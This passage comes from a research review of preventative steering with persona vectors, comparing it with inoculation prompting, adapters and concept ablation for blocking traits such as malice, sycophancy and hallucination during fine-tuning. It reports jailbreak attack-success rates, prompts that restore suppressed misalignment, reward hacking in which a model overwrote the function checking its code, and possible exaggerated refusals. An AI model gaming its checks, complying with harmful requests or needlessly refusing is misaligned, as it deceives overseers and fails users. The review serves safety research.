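A developer who doesn't know which data are harmful might use preventative steering in all fine-tuning. To test this, Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets: medical answers with mistakes, correct medical answers, and answers the model had generated itself. They again steered every layer. The model learned none of the three bad traits from the correct or self-generated answers, with or without steering, and its MMLU score barely changed.

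Steering still had an effect with these harmless data. The evil score stayed near zero, but the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero. This fits the overshoot in the two-number example. If the data do not push the model toward the trait, training can only adjust the weights to cancel the vector. Grant and colleagues saw something similar with optimism. The original model scored 77.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on optimistic answers raised the score to 88.7, while fine-tuning with preventative steering lowered it to 67.5, about ten points below the original.

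Less hallucination is welcome, but overshoot could be a problem for traits that people want in moderation. For example, a model with unusually little sycophancy might be needlessly disagreeable, and neither its trait score nor its MMLU score would show this.

One reader of the original results doubted that MMLU had held up, pointing out that a coefficient of 1.0 cut the evil score from about 90 to about 50 but also lowered MMLU from about 58% to about 50%. The reader did not say which panel of the results figure these numbers came from. In Anthropic's caption, panel (a) shows inference-time steering, which "can degrade general capabilities", and panel (b) shows preventative steering, which preserves them better. The reader was therefore probably looking at panel (a). If so, the loss is real but comes from inference-time steering, which Anthropic advises against.

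The authors described a preliminary experiment when another reader asked about harmless data. They fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding the "evil" vector with a coefficient of 3.0, which was enough to eliminate the trait when the answers contained mistakes. The model's MMLU score was 72.4 before fine-tuning, 68.8 after fine-tuning without steering and 72.3 after fine-tuning with it. The model still learned medicine with steering, as its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, the same as without steering.

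These numbers are encouraging, but they don't directly address the objection because they come from harmless data and probably from a different model. Tang and colleagues measured MMLU scores of about 70% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 58% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the starting score of 58% in the objection looks like Llama's.

In their own, more relevant experiments, they used preventative steering on both models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with data that do teach bad traits. As they varied the coefficient from 0 to 3, MMLU scores never changed by more than 2.1 points for any combination of model and trait. They steered only one layer and did not test the "evil" vector, but they found no loss close to eight points.

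### Effects on refusal

A model can keep all of its knowledge and still become more willing to help with a crime, which MMLU would not detect. Tang and colleagues looked for such changes in November 2026. They fine-tuned the three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, adding the matching vector, and then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. HarmBench yields an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The table shows this rate without steering and at the highest coefficient, along with the trait score that remained:

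| Model and trait | Attack success, c = 0 | Attack success, c = 3 | Trait score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

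Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at coefficients of 1.25 or less, where hallucination scores were still above 96 on every model. A developer who tracked only the trait score and MMLU would have concluded that steering had almost no effect.

Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. One plausible reason is that models decline to answer both when they refuse a request and when they admit ignorance, so the hallucination vector may partly represent a willingness to answer anything. If so, steering might also make a model refuse harmless requests. XSTest is designed to detect this exaggerated caution, but the audit used only its unsafe prompts.

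The training data also strongly affected refusal. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The hallucination data had evidently made it refuse less often, and steering may mostly have counteracted that. The audit did not include safety benchmarks for the original models, so its results cannot show whether steering made any model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

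The improvement was also uneven. Under strong hallucination steering, one Qwen model still complied with roughly 25% to 30% of unsafe requests on XSTest and the other with 37% to 43%, although their HarmBench and StrongREJECT results approached zero. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench fell to a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose.

With sycophancy steering, the changes were smaller and the benchmarks gave conflicting results. Llama complied with more of the HarmBench requests but fewer of the unsafe XSTest prompts (about 6.5%, down from 8.5%). Qwen2.5-7B improved on HarmBench and StrongREJECT but got slightly worse on XSTest. In Qwen2.5-14B, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have reached the wrong conclusion about any of the three models.

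Each result comes from a single training run, so a change as small as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% may be chance. The drops of 39 to 85 points with hallucination steering are too large and consistent to be chance. Tang and colleagues also chose the layers for Qwen2.5-14B by scaling up those of the 7B model, and other layers might have suppressed the traits more.

The audit does not show whether preventative steering is safer than inference-time steering. Tang and colleagues applied inference-time steering only to the original models, which showed the traits mildly, and not to the models fine-tuned without steering, whose trait scores were between 89 and 100. They also did not measure how inference-time steering affected refusals.

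## Why does preventative steering work, and how does it compare with other methods?

Preventative steering seems to work largely because adding the vector produces part of the change that training would otherwise produce by altering the weights. Measurements broadly support this explanation but show that it is incomplete. The main alternative, inoculation prompting, uses an instruction instead of a vector. In several tests it protects as well as preventative steering or better, but it does much less to reduce a trait the model already has.

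### A toy model

The following model is an illustration and leaves out nearly everything about a real network. Suppose that only the position along the persona vector v matters, and that fitting the training data requires a shift of d along v. Steering supplies c of that shift and the weights supply w, which starts at 0. The loss is

L = (d − w − c)²

Training moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, with a push of

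−dL/dw = 2(d − w − c)

The push reaches zero when w = d − c, and only this w remains after the developer removes the vector. With d = 3 and c = 1, the initial push is 4 and the weights end at 2 instead of 3. Raising c to 3 removes the push, so the weights don't change. Raising c to 5 makes the initial push −4, and the weights end at −2, further from the trait than they started.

The model also predicts that the loss before training, (d − c)², is lowest at c = d, where the push changes sign. Beyond that point, a larger c raises this loss but still lowers w. The final w doesn't depend on the starting w, so steering should remove an existing trait as effectively as it prevents a new one. A vector unrelated to the trait should not help, because the weights would learn to cancel it and still acquire the trait.

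### How well the toy model fits

Grant and colleagues ran the most detailed test. On their heavy "evil" data, the evil score fell as the steering coefficient rose, which fits the toy model. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place.

They also measured the push directly. For each token, they calculated how training would change the activation to lower the loss, then took the cosine between that change and the "evil" vector. A positive cosine means a push toward evil. The average was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with a coefficient of 2, so steering reversed the push. During training with the vector, the cosine moved toward zero, reaching −0.0040, as the toy model predicts when w approaches its final value.

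The explanation also fits results from models that already have the trait. Grant and colleagues retrained a model that already scored 91.7 for evil on the same data. Compared with retraining without steering, a steering coefficient of 2 lowered its final score by 61 points, and a coefficient of 9 lowered it by 88. At every coefficient they tried on both models, the reduction was within three points of the reduction in a fresh model.

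The loss before training was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, and the push changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Because steering adds c · v at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dc = Σ ⟨∇L, v⟩

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's activation and the sum runs over all tokens. The total push along v must therefore change sign where the loss is lowest, whether or not the toy model is right.

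Protection kept growing after the loss began to rise. At a coefficient of 2, the loss was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without steering. Steering can therefore protect the model without making the training data easier to predict.

The same numbers show where the toy model fails. If d is about 0.75, a coefficient of 1 should leave the model with no malice, as it had none originally, but it scored 63.3. With a coefficient of 2, the finished model's activations were lower along the "evil" vector than the original model's, yet it still scored 33.3. Position along this one vector evidently doesn't determine how malicious a model is.

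One likely reason is that weight updates and steering are not interchangeable. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains that part of a network takes an input x and outputs x + F(x). Fine-tuning changes only F, while steering shifts the whole sum, so each can produce functions that the other can't. For example, fine-tuning could make a model malicious only in response to certain questions, which a constant vector would not offset.

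### Changing the gradient directly

Grant and colleagues next changed the gradient directly, without steering. At every layer and token, they forced its component along the "evil" vector to point away from evil. After one pass through the "evil" data, the model's evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Forcing the component toward evil while training on harmless data gave a score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect, so the sign of this component can affect what a model learns. But forcing it toward evil on the "evil" data also lowered coherence from 89 to 31, and continuing either intervention beyond one pass made the model incoherent.

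Removing the component had much less effect. The model with no defense still scored 89.6 after the removal, so it could learn malice without a push along this vector. With preventative steering, removal raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so most of the protection remained. Steering therefore works partly by reversing the push, and the rest of its effect remains unexplained.

The measurement may still help a developer choose a vector before training. It correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. At a coefficient of 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

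It gave the wrong answer for hallucination. The hallucination vector strongly reversed the push, yet it still left the score at 86.0.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out at deployment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in all-caps Spanish. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

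They also tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One of these contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced misalignment on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behavior in the data, such as writing insecure code.

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. Others call this "explaining away". This explanation is supported by the finding that a prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. It would also explain why the model did not become misaligned in a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, since users there asked for insecure code and the request explained the flaws.

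Grant and colleagues found that "evil" prompts lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. The "evil" prompts brought the push along the "evil" vector only to about zero. Removing that component did not weaken the prompts' protection, so prompting must work mostly through other directions.

This account also predicts that prompting will do little about an existing trait, because a model that is already malicious assigns a high probability to malicious data. Grant and colleagues took a model that scored 34.3 for evil and trained it further on medium "evil" data. It then scored 30.3 without a defense, 25.5 on average with a single prompt, and 2.1 with steering at a coefficient of 2.

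In a fresh model, the strength of prompting depends on how many different prompts the developer uses. With one fixed prompt the evil score was 1.7. When the training program picked a prompt at random from a set for each example, the score was 31.6 with three prompts and 75.7 with ten. This makes it possible to compare the methods at similar evil scores, using the data that taught malice and capital letters together:

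| Method | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Steering, c = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Four prompts | 49.1 | 62.7% |
| Steering, c = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Steering, c = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Steering, c = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At each level, steering let the model learn somewhat more of the harmless habit of writing in capitals than prompting did, but neither method blocked nearly all the malice without also blocking the capitals. The prompting results depend heavily on the training recipe. With Tan and colleagues' recipe, a single "evil" prompt kept 39% of the capitals and let through 10% of the malice.

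Prompting did better than steering on other models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one prompt kept the evil score down to 0.9, while steering at a coefficient of 6 left it at 55.8. When the training data also taught the model to write in capitals, one prompt kept the evil score down to 2.5, and the model still wrote 83% of its letters in capitals. Prompting also reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than steering, to 60.7. Steering's slight advantage in the table is therefore weak evidence about which method a developer should choose for a different model or trait.

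### Prompts that bring the trait back

The main drawback of inoculation prompting is that a user can restore the trait by typing the inoculation prompt, or even something that resembles it. Riché and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned under prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", which asks for the opposite.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English prompt with a new token. They trained the token to stand for the trait, used it as the prompt during fine-tuning and deleted it before deployment so that users couldn't type it. They compared this with a version of ordinary inoculation prompting that also trains on clean examples. Each method was used while fine-tuning a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports, and the model was then tested with the English prompt. Its answers were misaligned 32% of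 the time with the ordinary version and 0.1% of the time with the new token. The token did not work for sycophancy or harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides harmful behavior without deleting it.

A persona vector isn't text that a user could type, but its protection may still depend partly on context, since Grant and colleagues' steered model scored much lower for evil with a different system prompt.

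### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They first trained an inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then froze it and trained a second adapter on data for the real task, which contained both the unwanted trait and something worth learning. They kept only the second adapter at deployment. The logic is the same as in preventative steering, but an adapter can change a model in more complicated ways than a constant vector can.

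Their comparison is the broadest so far, with nine setups across five model families. On average, no other older method did better than preventative steering or inoculation prompting at both suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than either of these two methods. A version with trainable gates, which adjust the adapter's strength for each token, kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more.

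The confidence intervals are too wide to show how large this advantage is, and the ranking varied between setups. The comparison may also understate steering's effect, because Riché and colleagues used a coefficient of 5 throughout but chose the best of three settings for one of the other methods. In a test on sports advice, Africa and Holmes found that the basic adapter made typed prompts less effective in two of three models but erased the wanted trait.

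Adapters have a clearer advantage when no prompt can produce the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: writing in an unfamiliar cipher, producing hate speech the model normally refuses to write, and sycophancy in a model not trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. Preventative steering worked for the cipher and the hate speech, while the adapters worked to some degree in all three cases.

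### Removing the direction instead of adding it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) appears to do the reverse of preventative steering. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, looked for directions that represent misaligned concepts, for example by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. They then fine-tuned the original model again while removing those directions. For a single direction u of length 1, the rule is

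h ← h − ⟨h, u⟩ · u

This sets the projection onto u to zero and also blocks any gradient along u. It reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both models could still write insecure code. People must inspect candidate directions and decide which ones represent something harmful. The method did worse on average than preventative steering in the nine-setup comparison.

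Chen and her co-authors suggested that removing a harmful direction, as CAFT does, can have a similar effect to adding one because CAFT sometimes is preventative steering. If a normal model's projection onto the "evil" direction is −2, setting it to zero has the same effect as adding 2, so the removal would push the activations toward evil.

The CAFT paper tested this by separating the method's two effects. One version changed the activations but let gradients pass through the direction. It worked almost as well as full CAFT in one of the two models and not at all in the other, where blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The suggestion may therefore be right for the first model, but it can't explain the second. The paper also doesn't check whether the changed activations in the first model pointed toward misalignment.

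Blocking gradients doesn't always help either. Grant and colleagues saw almost no effect when they removed the gradient along the "evil" vector. The choice of directions may explain why this result differs from CAFT's. CAFT blocks directions that researchers found by observing what fine-tuning changed, whereas a persona vector comes from prompting a model to act out a trait. Training may be able to produce the trait without using the persona vector's direction.

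### Preference training

The experiments so far train a model to imitate answers. In preference training, the model sees a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and learns to favor the first. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extended the idea of explaining away to this setting. If the reward for an answer is a sum of scores for separate concepts, the ideal trained model satisfies

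log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ sᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π* is the probability after training. Each sᵢ is the score for one concept, β controls how closely the model must stay to the original, and K depends only on the prompt. If one of the concepts is flattery, and steering already makes flattering answers more likely by the right amount, training doesn't need to build the flattery term into the weights. An inoculation prompt does the same through the input. One can also subtract the flattery score from the reward (reward shaping) or filter out data that would make the model more flattering.

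Bhalla and colleagues first tested these methods on traits they had planted in 5% of the training data, such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. Steering, prompting and reward shaping all substantially reduced the traits.

Results on unmodified data were less consistent. Preference training on Dolci, a public dataset, made models comply with more harmful requests. Prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering toward refusal on the preferred answers also worked poorly, and afterward the refusal vector had less effect on the model, as though training had adapted the model to counteract it. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, but reward shaping was the most reliable method across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

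The equation treats concepts as independent, but in real data they often aren't. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too. This resembles the loss of capital letters under "evil" steering and suggests that unintended changes to other behaviors are a problem for the whole family of methods.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. This can teach reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The large-scale evidence for reinforcement learning is about inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used it in high-risk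 training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Smaller experiments tested whether prompting prevents the hacking itself, and their results conflict. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models hacked nearly every task while training with an added instruction, but almost never did so once the instruction was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, a small Qwen model could overwrite the function that checked its code, and without protection it hacked 79% of the test problems. Prompting gave only modest protection, which varied widely between runs, and somewhat reduced coding performance. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), hacking rates with inoculation prompting still ranged from 23% to 45%.

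No comparable results appear to exist for preventative steering. The closest method is *VSPO* (2026), which is meant to instill a behavior rather than prevent one. It adds steering vectors during reinforcement learning to produce more varied behavior for training to select from. Preventative steering could even backfire in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers. Steering it toward cheating would probably make it cheat more often and earn rewards for it. Inoculation prompting carries the same risk, since the prompt can shift a model's attempts toward the unwanted strategy.
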